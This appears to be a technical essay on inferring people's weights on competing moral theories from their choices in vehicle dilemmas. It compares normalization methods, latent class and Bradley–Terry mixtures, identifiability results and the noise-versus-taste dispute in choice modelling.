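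Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, tries to combine equal say with room for unequal stakes. Each theory has the same total, $s$, to distribute over the available options:

$$CW_i'(A) = CW_i(A) \cdot \frac{s}{\sum_B CW_i(B)}$$

The range can then differ between theories. One of his examples is a choice between a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each and a hundred people with 101 each. Total utilitarianism gives nearly all of its points to the larger world, while average utilitarianism splits its points almost evenly.

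The scores can't be negative, however, so the result depends on each theory's zero point. In the vehicle dilemma the utilitarian scores are 5 and 1. If the rule-based scores are 0 for diverting and 1 for refraining, a broken rule is worth six lives. If they are 1 and 2, it is worth two lives, although the scores still differ by 1. If the utilitarian scores also count a hundred bystanders whom neither option affects, they become 105 and 101, and a broken rule is worth 206 lives with rule-based scores of 0 and 1. Leicht accepts some of this freedom as a way to represent how much is at stake according to a theory without a natural zero, but the modeller chooses the zero point.

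### Standardized predictors

Analysts often standardize their variables before a regression, subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that they can compare the coefficients of variables measured in different units. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that their normalization does the same if every theory's mean is set to zero, and they suggest summarizing their approach as "compare them via their z-scores" (a z-score is a standardized value). An analyst who standardizes lives and broken rules and then turns the coefficients into percentages has therefore equalized the variance of the two theories over the dilemmas in her study.

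With $s_U$ and $s_R$ as the standard deviations of the extra lives and the broken rules, the utilitarian weight becomes

$$\frac{c_U\, s_U}{c_U\, s_U + c_R\, s_R}$$

and one broken rule is worth $s_U / s_R$ lives. Suppose half of the dilemmas involve breaking one rule and half involve none, so that $s_R$ is 0.5. If the extra lives run evenly from 1 to 5, $s_U$ is 1.41. The standardized coefficients are 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 for lives and 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.20 for rules, and the utilitarian weight is 1.13 / 2.33, or 0.485. If the lives run from 1 to 100, the standardized coefficient for lives is 23.1 and the weight is 0.95.

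| Extra lives at stake | Standard deviation of lives | Lives that one broken rule is worth | Weight on utilitarianism | Weight on the rule-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1.41 | 2.8 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| 1 to 20 | 5.77 | 11.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 100 | 28.87 | 57.7 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The respondents are the same in every row and always trade three lives against one broken rule, so the dilemmas account for the whole change between rows. Real people might respond less to the hundredth life than to the first, which would change the coefficients too. The weights also depend on how often the dilemmas involve a broken rule. If only one in twenty does, $s_R$ falls to 0.22, and the utilitarian weight in the study with 1 to 5 lives rises from 0.485 to 0.68.

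Standardized coefficients are still useful for seeing what drove the answers in a particular study. In the study with up to a hundred lives at stake, differences in the number of lives accounted for most of the variation in people's choices. That result depended on the questionnaire as well as the respondents, so it could have been different with other questions.

The usual way of standardizing also differs in one respect from the version of equal variance that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour. They take the variance among the options within each decision and average it over decisions. In a dilemma with two options that differ by $L$ lives, that variance is $L^2/4$, so it is large whenever many lives are at stake. The usual method uses the standard deviation of $L$ across dilemmas, which is large only when the number of lives varies a lot between them. With 1 to 5 lives at stake,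 the within-decision version makes a broken rule worth 4.7 lives and gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.485. An analyst who chooses equal variance therefore still has to specify which variance to use.

### The study's options or all possible options

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish narrow normalizations, which consider only the options in the current decision, from broad ones, which cover every decision the person might face. They prefer broad ones, partly because narrow ones can produce cyclical choices. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories, which rank three options from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. When only two of the options are available, a narrow method gives every theory the same difference in value between them, so the option that two of the three theories prefer wins. The method therefore recommends A over B, B over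 C, and C over A. Broad methods also allow a decision to matter more on one theory than on another, which narrow methods can't. For example, whether to tell a lie can matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on Kant's theory.

Unlike normalizing each dilemma separately, standardizing over a whole study sets a single exchange rate for all the dilemmas, so it does not produce circles or self-defeating plans within the study. But the rate depends on which dilemmas the experimenters chose, and they usually choose dilemmas that yield precise estimates rather than dilemmas that represent the decisions people face. Two laboratories can therefore test the same people, obtain the same raw coefficients and report different moral outlooks.

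Normalizing over all possible options would remove the dependence on the questionnaire, but total utilitarianism has no best possible option, since a happier world is always conceivable. Gustafsson points out that the theory's range of value therefore has no limit and that its variance may be undefined. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord deal with this by weighting the options with the person's "fundamental prior", a probability distribution that does not change as she learns more about the world. Gustafsson doubts that what a conscientious person should do today could depend on her past priors, and cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that these probabilities have no independent justification. Gustafsson also argues that using her current probabilities instead would, in effect, make the method depend again on the options available to her.

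The weighting greatly changes the result in the running example. Suppose almost all decisions put 1 to 5 extra lives at stake, but one in ten thousand involves a million. The standard deviation of lives is then about 10,000. If half of the decisions still involve a broken rule, breaking one rule counts as much as losing about 20,000 lives, and the weight on the rule-based theory is 0.00015. If those disasters occur in only one decision in a million, the weight is ten times as large. An analyst's estimate of people's belief in moral rules would therefore depend on her estimate of how often disasters happen.

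MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that people will often have little idea where an option falls among all possible ones. They reply that they are describing which choice is correct, not a procedure that anyone could follow. That may satisfy a moral philosopher, but an analyst coding a data set needs a procedure.

### A good that both theories value

Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, bases comparisons on what the theories value, not on how widely their scores spread. He describes Clara, who is certain that pleasure is valuable and unsure whether beauty is valuable too. Her credence is $p$ in a theory that values only pleasure and $1-p$ in one that values both. The second theory specifies how much beauty is worth as much as one unit of pleasure, and Tarsney calls that amount an "aestheton". Since Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, a unit of it ("hedon")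 can serve as the common measure:

$$EV(O) = \text{hedons}(O) + (1-p)\,\text{aesthetons}(O)$$

The runaway vehicle can be handled the same way if the rule-based theory is a moderate one that also values lives. On this theory, saving a life is worth 1, as on utilitarianism, and breaking a rule is as bad as losing $m$ lives. For a respondent with credence $q$ in this theory, the expected advantage of diverting is $L - q\,m\,R$, where $L$ and $R$ are again the extra lives and the broken rules. Her choices show that $q\,m$ is 3, so her credence is 0.25 if $m$ is 12 and 0.75 if $m$ is 4. But $m$ is now part of the moderate theory, which must specify how many lives justify breaking a rule, rather than a comparison between theories. An analyst who states the theory fully can calculate the credence if the respondent has the same theory in mind and maximizes expected choiceworthiness. If the analyst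 leaves $m$ open, $q$ and $m$ trade off against each other just as $p$ and $k$ did.

Under this coding, $m$ must be at least 3, because $q$ cannot exceed 1. So no mixture of utilitarianism with a theory on which breaking a rule is as bad as losing two lives could produce these choices. If $m$ is exactly 3, then $q$ is 1 and the respondent is not morally uncertain.

Equal variance would give a different result, because it ignores what the theories have in common. Suppose $m$ is 4, the dilemmas involve 1 to 5 lives, and half the dilemmas at each number of lives involve a broken rule. The standard deviation is 1.41 for utilitarianism and 2.45 for the moderate theory. Equalizing the standard deviations makes a life worth 58% as much on the moderate theory as on utilitarianism, although the respondent has no doubt about what a life is worth. Tarsney notes that MacAskill originally recommended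 equalizing variance only for theories that offer no other basis for comparison.

However, a shared good can give an extreme theory all the influence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a person who is 99.9999% certain of utilitarianism. Her remaining credence is in a theory that values lives in the same way but permits a lie only if the benefit is as great as saving $10^{100}$ lives. With lives as the common measure, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing about $10^{94}$ lives, so she should not lie even to save billions of people. Equal variance would prevent this, but it would make a life count for almost nothing on the extreme theory.

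Tarsney acknowledges that his approach has limits, because two theories can value the same thing without valuing it equally. His example is an agent who divides her credence between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of well-being. The double weight could mean that the worse off count for more than they do under utilitarianism, or that the better off count for less. The theory's reasons for the double weight may settle the question. If the reason is that deprivation is an evil in addition to the suffering it causes, the worse off count for more. If the theory offers no reasons, the interests of the worse off count for between one and two times as much as under utilitarianism. A rough comparison is still enough to make many decisions. An analyst could also report a range. If she can defend only the claim that a broken rule is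 worth between one and three lives, the weight on the rule-based theory lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

The original rule-based theory, which counts only broken rules, has nothing in common with utilitarianism. Tarsney allows a third theory to link two such theories. For example, a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge could link one that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge. The moderate theory could link utilitarianism with the rule-based theory in the same way, if the respondent has some credence in it. If she takes several moderate theories seriously, they must all set the same rate of exchange between lives and rules. Tarsney calls a group of theories with enough in common a comparability class, and admits that such classes "may turn out to be few, small, and far between".

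### If the theories cannot be compared

Gustafsson doubts that there is any non-arbitrary exchange rate between moral theories, because the theories typically don't include one. He considers a proposal to derive the rates from a person's overall judgments about what is best given her uncertainty. If her judgments are coherent and she never favours an option that is worse on every theory, they imply a definite set of rates. But many sets of judgments meet these conditions, and he sees no reason to favour one set over the others.

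He then considers a universal scale of moral value on which every theory places its options. Such a scale allows two versions of utilitarianism that agree about every ranking and every ratio of differences, even though everything matters twice as much on one as on the other. No argument for utilitarianism supports one version over the other, so any division of credence between them is arbitrary, and so is the resulting expected choiceworthiness.

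This is a strong argument against there being a correct value of $k$ for analysts to discover, but respondents could still have a $k$ of their own. A person can settle on an exchange rate for no good reason and keep to it, as Gustafsson himself says she should to avoid self-defeating plans. An analyst who knew from some other source that her credence in the rule-based theory was 0.6 could work out from the three-lives rate that her $k$ was 2. That value might accurately describe her psychology even if it had no ethical justification.

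But if a respondent makes no comparison at all, there is no value of $k$ to put in the formula for $p$. A reported weight of 0.75 then doesn't estimate her credence even poorly, because her choices don't imply any credence. Collecting more answers or choosing a better normalization would not help. The exchange rate of three lives still correctly describes how she chooses, and a sceptic can accept it as a description of her choices.

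Tarsney replies to sceptics that comparisons can also fail within a single theory, for instance between duties to one's country and to one's family, and that nobody concludes from this that people should never weigh one value against another. He tentatively suggests that a person could weigh theories within a comparability class and, if the classes prove incomparable, choose between them by another method, such as following the class she finds most plausible. Gustafsson's example counts against that last step, because the woman who expects to hear a new argument also goes up both times if she follows her favourite theory.

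Still, people may well decide in this way. Someone who followed only utilitarianism would ignore broken rules, and someone who followed only the original rule-based theory would ignore the number of lives, so neither could have coefficients of 0.8 and 2.4. But the combined answers of a group containing both kinds of people could depend on both lives and rules. A sceptic about comparisons could then ask what proportion of the group follows each theory, without having to say how many lives a broken rule is worth.

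## Giving each theory its own choice rule and a share of the choices

A latent class model, which gives each theory its own softmax rule and inverse temperature, estimates that proportion. A fraction $s_R$ of the answers comes from the rule-based theory and the rest, $s_U$, from utilitarianism. If diverting the vehicle saves $L$ extra lives and breaks $R$ rules, then

$$P(\text{divert}) = s_U\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_U L}} + s_R\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_R R}}$$

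Unlike the weights in a weighted sum, the class shares, $s_U$ and $s_R$, are proportions from the start and add up to 1, so the analyst never has to add coefficients in different units. Counting lives in groups of five instead of one by one makes $\beta_U$ five times as large and leaves both shares unchanged. Researchers in the Netherlands have used a model of this kind for choices about transport. A result such as "40% of the answers are rule-based" can be read as a count, though it leaves open what any one person believes. But the analyst now has to estimate a separate inverse temperature for each theory, and she may be unable to tell a large share of noisy answers from a small share of consistent ones.

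### Theories that only rank options

Suppose each theory says only that one option is better than the other, worse, or equal to it. Let $d_i$ be +1 if theory $i$ favours option $A$, −1 if it favours the alternative and 0 if it is indifferent, and let $b_i$ be the theory's inverse temperature. An answer that comes from theory $i$ agrees with the theory's ranking with probability $1/(1+e^{-b_i})$, which can also be written as

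$$\frac{1 + \tanh(b_i/2)}{2}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is here just the proportion of answers that follow the theory minus the proportion that go against it. It is 0 when people guess, 0.5 when they follow the theory 75% of the time, and close to 1 when they almost always follow it. Averaging over the theories gives

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i \tanh(b_i/2)\, d_i$$

Each share appears only in a product with its own tanh term, $s_i \tanh(b_i/2)$. With unlimited answers, the analyst could determine each product but could not separate the share from the consistency.

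Say that 85% of respondents choose the option that both theories favour, and that 55% follow the rule when the theories conflict. The formula then requires the two products to add up to 0.7 and to differ by 0.1, so the product is 0.4 for the rule-based theory and 0.3 for utilitarianism. Since tanh cannot exceed 1, each share must be at least as large as its product. The rule-based share can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.7:

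| Rule-based share | Utilitarian share | Rule-based answers that follow the rule | Utilitarian answers that save more lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.57 | 0.43 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 79% | 100% |

One analyst could report a utilitarian majority and another a large rule-based majority, and no anonymous answer to such dilemmas would be evidence against either report. Dilemmas in which one theory is indifferent don't help, because every row predicts that 70% of respondents follow the rule-based theory when only it has a preference, and that 65% follow utilitarianism when only it has one. An analyst can get a single figure, 0.57, by assuming that both theories are equally noisy, but would need other evidence for that assumption.

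The range is 0.3 wide, twice the 15% of answers that go against both theories. For any number of theories, the width is twice the proportion of answers that go against all of them, so the analyst can use that proportion to judge whether a share is reliable. If 99% of respondents choose the option that all the theories favour, the range is only two percentage points wide. If the study contains no dilemmas on which the theories agree, the analyst knows only that the products differ by 0.1, and the rule-based share could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

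A third group adds to the ambiguity, because the same answers could come from 40% who always follow the rule, 30% who always save more lives and 30% who toss a coin. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse this kind of ambiguity without assuming a softmax rule. If anonymous answers split evenly between two options, everyone may be choosing at random, two equal camps may disagree consistently, or nobody may have a preference and the survey may have forced them to pick. They prove that letting people abstain reveals how often they have no strict preference, provided that they abstain whenever they have none. Allowing abstention would not separate the shares of the remaining groups from their noise.

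The average utility across the classes is no easier to find. Multiplying the rule-based share by its inverse temperature gives 1.10 in the second row of the table and 0.91 in the last. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes the same obstacle in training language models on pooled human preferences, where anonymous choices can't reveal the average reward across users who want different things.

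A latent class model can also fit answers that came from a weighted sum. The respondents with coefficients of 0.8 and 2.4 followed the rule in 83% of one-life conflicts and chose the option both theories favoured 96% of the time. A latent class model reproduces both figures exactly with a rule-based share between 0.79 and 0.87, although the rule-based theory had a weight of 0.75 in the weighted sum. Adding a dilemma in which diverting saves one extra life and breaks no rule could tell the models apart. The weighted sum predicts that 69% will divert, while the latent class model predicts 56% because its rule-based answers split evenly when no rule is at stake.

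### Theories with graded utilities

Under utilitarianism, one option can be better than another by a larger or smaller amount, so an analyst can use the number of lives to estimate how noisy the utilitarian answers are. How well this works depends on how large the utility differences are compared with the noise.

When they are small, the softmax curve is almost a straight line, and the model becomes approximately

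$$P(\text{divert}) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(s_U \beta_U L - s_R \beta_R R\right)$$

Each theory's share and inverse temperature now affect the answers only through their product. A weighted sum with coefficients $s_U\beta_U$ and $s_R\beta_R$ would give the same approximation, so the analyst can no longer tell the two models apart. The problem of units also returns, because counting lives in groups of five multiplies $s_U\beta_U$ by five.

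At the other extreme, the theories' choices are nearly deterministic. If a quarter of the answers are utilitarian, almost exactly a quarter of respondents divert when the theories conflict, whether four lives are at stake or forty. The analyst can therefore read the share from the frequency of responses without knowing the inverse temperatures.

Two hypothetical populations face dilemmas in which diverting always breaks one rule. In the first, a quarter of the answers are utilitarian, with an inverse temperature of 0.4 per life, and the rule-based answers follow the rule 77% of the time. In the second, half of the answers are utilitarian, with an inverse temperature of 0.2 per life, and the rule-based answers follow the rule 90% of the time. The utilitarian share times its inverse temperature is 0.1 in both.

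| Extra lives saved by diverting | Divert, if the utilitarian share is 0.25 | Divert, if the utilitarian share is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 41.5% | 46.6% |
| 20 | 42.5% | 54.1% |
| 100 | 42.5% | 55.0% |

In practice, a study with one life at stake could not distinguish these populations, but a study with twenty easily could. Both curves start at 30% when diverting saves no extra lives and level off once utilitarian answers almost always favour diverting. Each curve rises by half its population's utilitarian share, a rise of 12.5 points in one population and 25 in the other.

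An analyst who trusts the softmax rule does not have to wait for the curve to level off. Let $E(L)$ be the increase over the 30% starting point. Then

$$\frac{E(2L)}{E(L)} = \frac{2}{1+\tanh^2(\beta_U L/2)}$$

Doubling the number of lives doubles the increase if the answers are very noisy and adds nothing if they are already certain. Going from four lives to eight multiplies the increase by 1.39 in the first population and 1.75 in the second. The analyst can use this ratio to work out the inverse temperature, and then the share of choices.

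However, she is then inferring the share from a slight bend in the curve, and the bend could have another cause. Suppose half of the answers are utilitarian but respond to the square root of the number of lives, with an inverse temperature of 0.2. Going from four lives to eight would then multiply the increase by 1.40. An analyst who assumed that every life counted equally would conclude that only 15% of the answers were utilitarian.

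Even without that mistake, the data cannot confirm the assumed curve. Suppose the first population's utilitarian share is really 0.5, but the utilitarian answers approach 75% in favour of diverting as the stakes rise, instead of 100%. With the right curve in between, this produces the same percentages for every number of lives. Only the assumption that utilitarian answers eventually become certain rules it out. A good fit would not confirm the curve either. Hess and Train cite a theorem that mixed logit models, the family that includes latent class models, can approximate any choice model arbitrarily closely. Similar assumptions about shape underlie the dispute over separating noise from preference between people.

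Economists who estimate the shares of two types of risk preference also rely on variation in the stakes. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023) describes customers who have one of two utility functions and choose in two settings, and its method requires prices that vary for reasons unrelated to the customers' tastes. An experimenter who assigns the number of lives at random creates that kind of variation, but the range must still be wide enough for the curve to level off.

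### Several answers from each person

If people keep to one theory, knowing which answers came from the same person can replace some of these assumptions. In the earlier example, the theories only rank options, 85% of respondents choose the option both theories favour, and 55% follow the rule when the theories conflict. We now assume that each respondent keeps to one theory and that, given the theory, her errors on different questions are independent.

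The analyst first asks everyone the same conflict dilemma twice. If the rule-based share is 0.4, only the utilitarians make errors. A utilitarian switches answers when exactly one of her two answers is an error, which has a probability of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so 0.6 × 0.375 = 22.5% of respondents switch. If the share is 0.7, only the rule-followers make errors, and 23.6% of respondents switch. The analyst would need more than 6,000 respondents for this difference to reach two standard errors.

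Between these extremes, the switching rate rises to 25.5% at the point where both groups are equally noisy, then falls. A rate of 23.6% is therefore consistent with a rule-based share of either 0.70 or 0.43, and adding respondents would not show which is correct.

One repeat does measure how far people differ from one another in a lasting way. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as the variance in average answers between types of people, with the two options coded as +1 and −1. They prove that it equals twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with herself, so one repeat determines it exactly. Two different respondents disagree about the conflict dilemma 49.5% of the time, so persistent disagreement is 0.54 if the rule-based share is 0.4 and 0.52 if it is 0.7. Quite different shares therefore give almost the same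 value.

The analyst would learn more by following the conflict dilemma with one in which the theories agree. About 15% of respondents will choose the option that both theories reject, and she can look at how they answered the conflict dilemma. If the rule-based share is 0.4, these respondents are all utilitarians, and 25% of them followed the rule. If it is 0.7, they all belong to the rule-based group, and 79% of them followed the rule. Every share in between gives a different percentage, so this one extra question is enough to determine the share.

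This method requires each group to make errors equally often in both dilemmas. That may well be false, since conflicts are presumably harder. If the error rates can differ, the analyst has five unknowns: the share and each group's choice probability in each dilemma. Two dilemmas have four patterns of answers, but these supply only three independent numbers because their frequencies add up to 100%. With three dilemmas, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

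*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition under which three occasions are enough. For each occasion, let $v$ be the largest number such that any $v$ types could each choose a different option. If there are $r$ types and the three values of $v$ add up to at least $2r+2$, then the shares and all the choice probabilities are generically identified, meaning that exceptions exist but parameters drawn at random would have no chance of hitting one. Two theories and three two-option dilemmas meet the condition, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Three theories would need a total of 8, which is more than three two-option dilemmas can give, but three dilemmas with three options each can reach it.

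If both classes make errors equally often when the theories agree, a dilemma on which the theories agree doesn't help tell the classes apart, and the analyst should use three different conflicts instead. The theorem also doesn't label the classes, so she has to decide which one is rule-based, for instance by checking which follows the rule more often.

Asking the same conflict dilemma three times also works. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that $2m-1$ answers from each person always determine a mixture of $m$ groups, whatever the groups' distributions, and that $2m-2$ answers sometimes fail to. Two theories therefore need three answers, and three theories need five. For yes-or-no answers, *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) traces the same threshold to a 1963 result by Teicher. The threshold arises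 because $k$ answers per person reveal only the first $k$ moments of people's response tendencies, so two answers give the average and the spread but not the skew. In the example, shares of 0.43 and 0.70 produce the same switching rate, but 39% of respondents should follow the rule three times in a row if the share is 0.43, and 34% if it is 0.70.

Longer sequences make the difference obvious. After ten conflict dilemmas:

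| Rule-based share | Respondents who follow the rule all ten times | Respondents who save more lives all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.70 | 6% | 30% |

When 40% of people never break the rule, or 30% always save more lives, the analyst can measure the size of the consistent group almost directly by counting respondents. She no longer needs to assume a logistic curve, but she still needs people's errors to be independent. A respondent who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than she is.

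All of this fails if people switch theories from one question to the next. Each answer to the conflict dilemma then independently has a 55% chance of following the rule. Respondents change their answers 49.5% of the time whether the rule-based share is 0.4 or 0.7, and longer sequences of answers don't reveal the share either. Kops and colleagues allow their types to be different people or different states of one person, but their result for several occasions requires the type to stay the same across the linked answers. If a person's state lasted for a whole sitting, asking three questions in a sitting could still reveal how often she was in each state.

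Asking the same conflict dilemma twice can at least show that people may be switching theories. If people kept to one theory and were equally noisy whether the theories conflicted or agreed, at most 25.5% of them would change their answer. A higher rate means that some people changed theories between the two answers, or that people make more errors when the theories conflict than when they agree.

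Models of how a person deliberates within a single decision are similarly hard to estimate from choices. Szép (2022), in *Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models*, tested one such model, Decision Field Theory. In two special cases, the parameters of the process could not be identified from choices at all. In simulations of the general model, the estimates of its psychological parameters were biased. Szép concluded that choice data alone are not enough to recover a process of deliberation accurately.

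### Comparing many items anonymously

Some studies collect only anonymous answers but cover many items, as when people compare pairs of wrongs. An analyst can then fit a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, in which each group has its own severity score for every wrong. This model has more unknowns than the mixtures above, but each additional wrong also adds many new comparisons.

Four wrongs give six pairs to compare but seven unknowns: three scores in each of the two groups, after fixing one wrong's score at zero, and the share. Five wrongs give ten pairs and nine unknowns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that five items are enough to identify the scores and the share in almost all cases, though not which group is which. The theorem covers two groups and assumes that the analyst knows the choice frequency for every pair.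 Zhang and colleagues turned the choice probabilities into polynomial equations, used algebra software to check that one case had no other solutions, and then extended the result to almost all cases and to larger numbers of items.

More informative questions reduce the number of items needed. Zhang and colleagues show that four are enough if people rank the whole list or pick one item from every set of three. A ranking helps because it contains several comparisons known to come from the same person. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem by Zhao and colleagues (2016) for larger mixtures. If everyone ranks all $n$ items and $n$ is at least 6, the mixture is generically identified for up to $\lfloor (n-2)/2 \rfloor!$ groups. That allows two groups with six items and six groups with eight. Fang and colleagues say many questions remain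 open for pairwise comparisons with more than two groups.

The word "generically" again allows for exceptions that a moral psychologist could easily meet. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. Suppose one group finds lying and theft worse than all other wrongs, and the other finds both milder by the same factor. Every comparison then splits evenly across the two groups. The same would happen if one group found lying worse and theft milder, and the other the reverse. Even with unlimited anonymous answers, an analyst could not tell whether people who condemn lying also tend to condemn theft.

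Theories that only rank options can be another exception. Suppose a study compares outcomes in which the larger group either survives or dies and the rule is either kept or broken. Each theory then gives its outcomes only two different scores, and the choice probabilities again depend only on share times $\tanh(b/2)$. Even with more outcomes of the same kind, the choices would be consistent with any rule-based share between 0.4 and 0.7. The theorem applies to almost all randomly drawn scores, but experimenters usually design simpler dilemmas.

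## What the noise term contains and how to measure it

Response noise can have very different causes. A respondent may press the wrong button or skim the question. She may be torn and decide differently each time, or change her mind between sessions. She may also respond consistently to something the analyst never recorded, such as the ages of the people in danger. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) lists continuing deliberation, difficulty and complexity as reasons why people's moral answers vary, none of which is carelessness.

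*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) contrasts two views of this randomness. Economists tend to think that a person would choose the same way every time, and that her choices look random only because the analyst doesn't know all her tastes or everything about the options. Mathematical psychologists think the person herself varies from one choice to the next. Fiebig and colleagues side with the psychologists for experiments with repeated choices, because people sometimes pick A over B and later pick B over an improved version of A. But a data set can contain both kinds of randomness.

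### A consideration the analyst left out

Suppose one question asks whether to save one extra life and another asks whether to break one rule. Age is the only other factor. In half of the cases, diverting the vehicle saves younger people than refraining does, and in the other half it saves older people. The analyst did not record the ages. One group of respondents ignores age and has the usual coefficients of 0.8 per life and 2.4 per broken rule. A second group has the same coefficients, but age also raises or lowers its log odds by 2.

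In the second group, the probability of saving the extra life is 0.94 when age favours it and 0.23 when age counts against it. The analyst sees only the average, 0.59, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.35.

| Group | Saves the extra life | Keeps the rule | Fitted coefficient per life | Fitted coefficient per broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores age | 69% | 92% | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Cares about age | 59% | 79% | 0.35 | 1.34 |

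The second group cares as much about lives and rules as the first and answers as carefully, although the coefficients make it look otherwise. Adding age to the model would return both coefficients to their original values.

The omission also raises the exchange rate from 3 lives per broken rule to 3.8, and the normalized weight on the rule-based theory from 0.75 to 0.79. The two coefficients would have shrunk in the same proportion only if the missing consideration had widened the random part of utility without changing its shape. Noise therefore cancels out of the normalized weights only when it has the shape that the softmax rule assumes.

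According to Hess and Train, the more a person's choices depend on factors outside the model, the smaller that person's coefficients are on everything inside it. Choice modellers call this variation between people "scale heterogeneity" and have argued for years about whether anyone can measure it.

### The dispute over noise and taste

Let $v_{nk}$ be the value that person $n$ places on consideration $k$, such as lives or rules, and let $\beta_n$ be her inverse temperature. Her coefficient is the product $c_{nk} = \beta_n v_{nk}$. Many analysts let coefficients vary between people according to a normal distribution, in what they call a mixed logit model. Fiebig and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2010, thought that much of this variation was really variation in noise. They proposed a model that allows for both:

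$$c_{nk} = \beta_n \bar v_k + \left[\gamma + (1-\gamma)\beta_n\right] d_{nk}$$

Here $\bar v_k$ is the average value in the population and $d_{nk}$ is the person's departure from it. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the inverse temperature also rescales the departures. If $\gamma$ is 0, the formula reduces to $\beta_n(\bar v_k + d_{nk})$. They assumed that the departures were normally distributed and that the inverse temperature was lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed).

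Fiebig and colleagues fitted the model to ten data sets about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, models with varying noise beat the ordinary mixed logit in all ten. The new model better described people at the extremes. Among 328 people who each made 32 choices between pizza services, some always chose the fresher ingredients or always chose the lower price, while others hardly responded to the descriptions. Varying noise seemed to matter more for medical tests and phones than for pizza and holidays, and the researchers tentatively suggested that noise differs more between people when the options are complex.

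Hess and Rose (*Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, 2012) replied that the data determine only the product of inverse temperature and value. The product of two random quantities can have a wider range of distributions than a single normal variable, so a model that uses it may fit better even if everyone is equally noisy. Fiebig and colleagues had themselves written that the two kinds of model were "just different ways of specifying the distribution of coefficient heterogeneity".

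Hess and Rose illustrated the point with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes differing in time and cost. When the values of time and money were normally distributed and correlated, adding a random inverse temperature raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 307 points with one extra parameter. When all the distributions were lognormal, the improvement was only 3 points, which Hess and Rose attributed to simulation error. The product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal, so the random inverse temperature could no longer add flexibility. The 307-point improvement was therefore not strong evidence that people differed in noise.

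Two of their lognormal models had five parameters each and fitted almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −9,326.45 and −9,326.70. In one, people differed greatly in noise, and their values of time and money varied independently. The other had no separate noise term, and the two values were correlated. The choice between these accounts can affect the estimates. A simpler model in which people differed only in noise lowered the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 37.91 to 8.65 Danish kroner.

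Hess and Train illustrate the problem with an analyst who studies choices of household appliances and finds a correlation of 0.3 between people's coefficients for rebates and for attractive financing. Some people may respond strongly to both, which makes the correlation more positive. Others may want a rebate because they dislike borrowing, which makes it more negative. Differences in noise also make it more positive, because a consistent chooser has large coefficients on both. The 0.3 is the net result, and the analyst cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

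The same thing happens with lives and rules. Suppose all the coefficients are lognormal and people's noise is unrelated to their values. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln c_U) = \mathrm{Var}(\ln \beta) + \mathrm{Var}(\ln v_U)$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ln c_U, \ln c_R) = \mathrm{Var}(\ln \beta) + \mathrm{Cov}(\ln v_U, \ln v_R)$$

and the variance for rules has the same form as the one for lives. The analyst can estimate two variances and one covariance, but she has four unknowns. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.3, all of these populations fit:

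| Variance of log inverse temperature | Variance of each log value | Correlation between the log values of lives and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.75 |

In the first population, everyone's answers are equally noisy, and people who care more about lives also tend to care more about rules. In the last, some people's answers are much noisier than others', and those who care more about lives tend to care less about rules. A psychologist would draw opposite conclusions from the two populations, and collecting more answers would not help her choose between them.

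She could still measure how much people differ in their exchange rates, because the log of the ratio between the two coefficients has a variance of 1.4 in all three rows. Hess and Train recommend letting all the coefficients correlate freely, since a model that forbids correlation can misstate how widely such ratios vary. An analyst can also test whether the data rule out a model in which noise is the only source of correlation. If they don't, she may say that noise alone could have produced the pattern, but not that it did, because the test may have been too weak to detect other sources.

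Latent class models have the same problem. In a "scale-adjusted" version, each class contains subgroups with the same values but different amounts of noise. Hess and Train point out that an ordinary latent class model with enough classes could contain exactly the same groups, so the analyst is assuming that one group is noisier rather than less concerned about both lives and rules.

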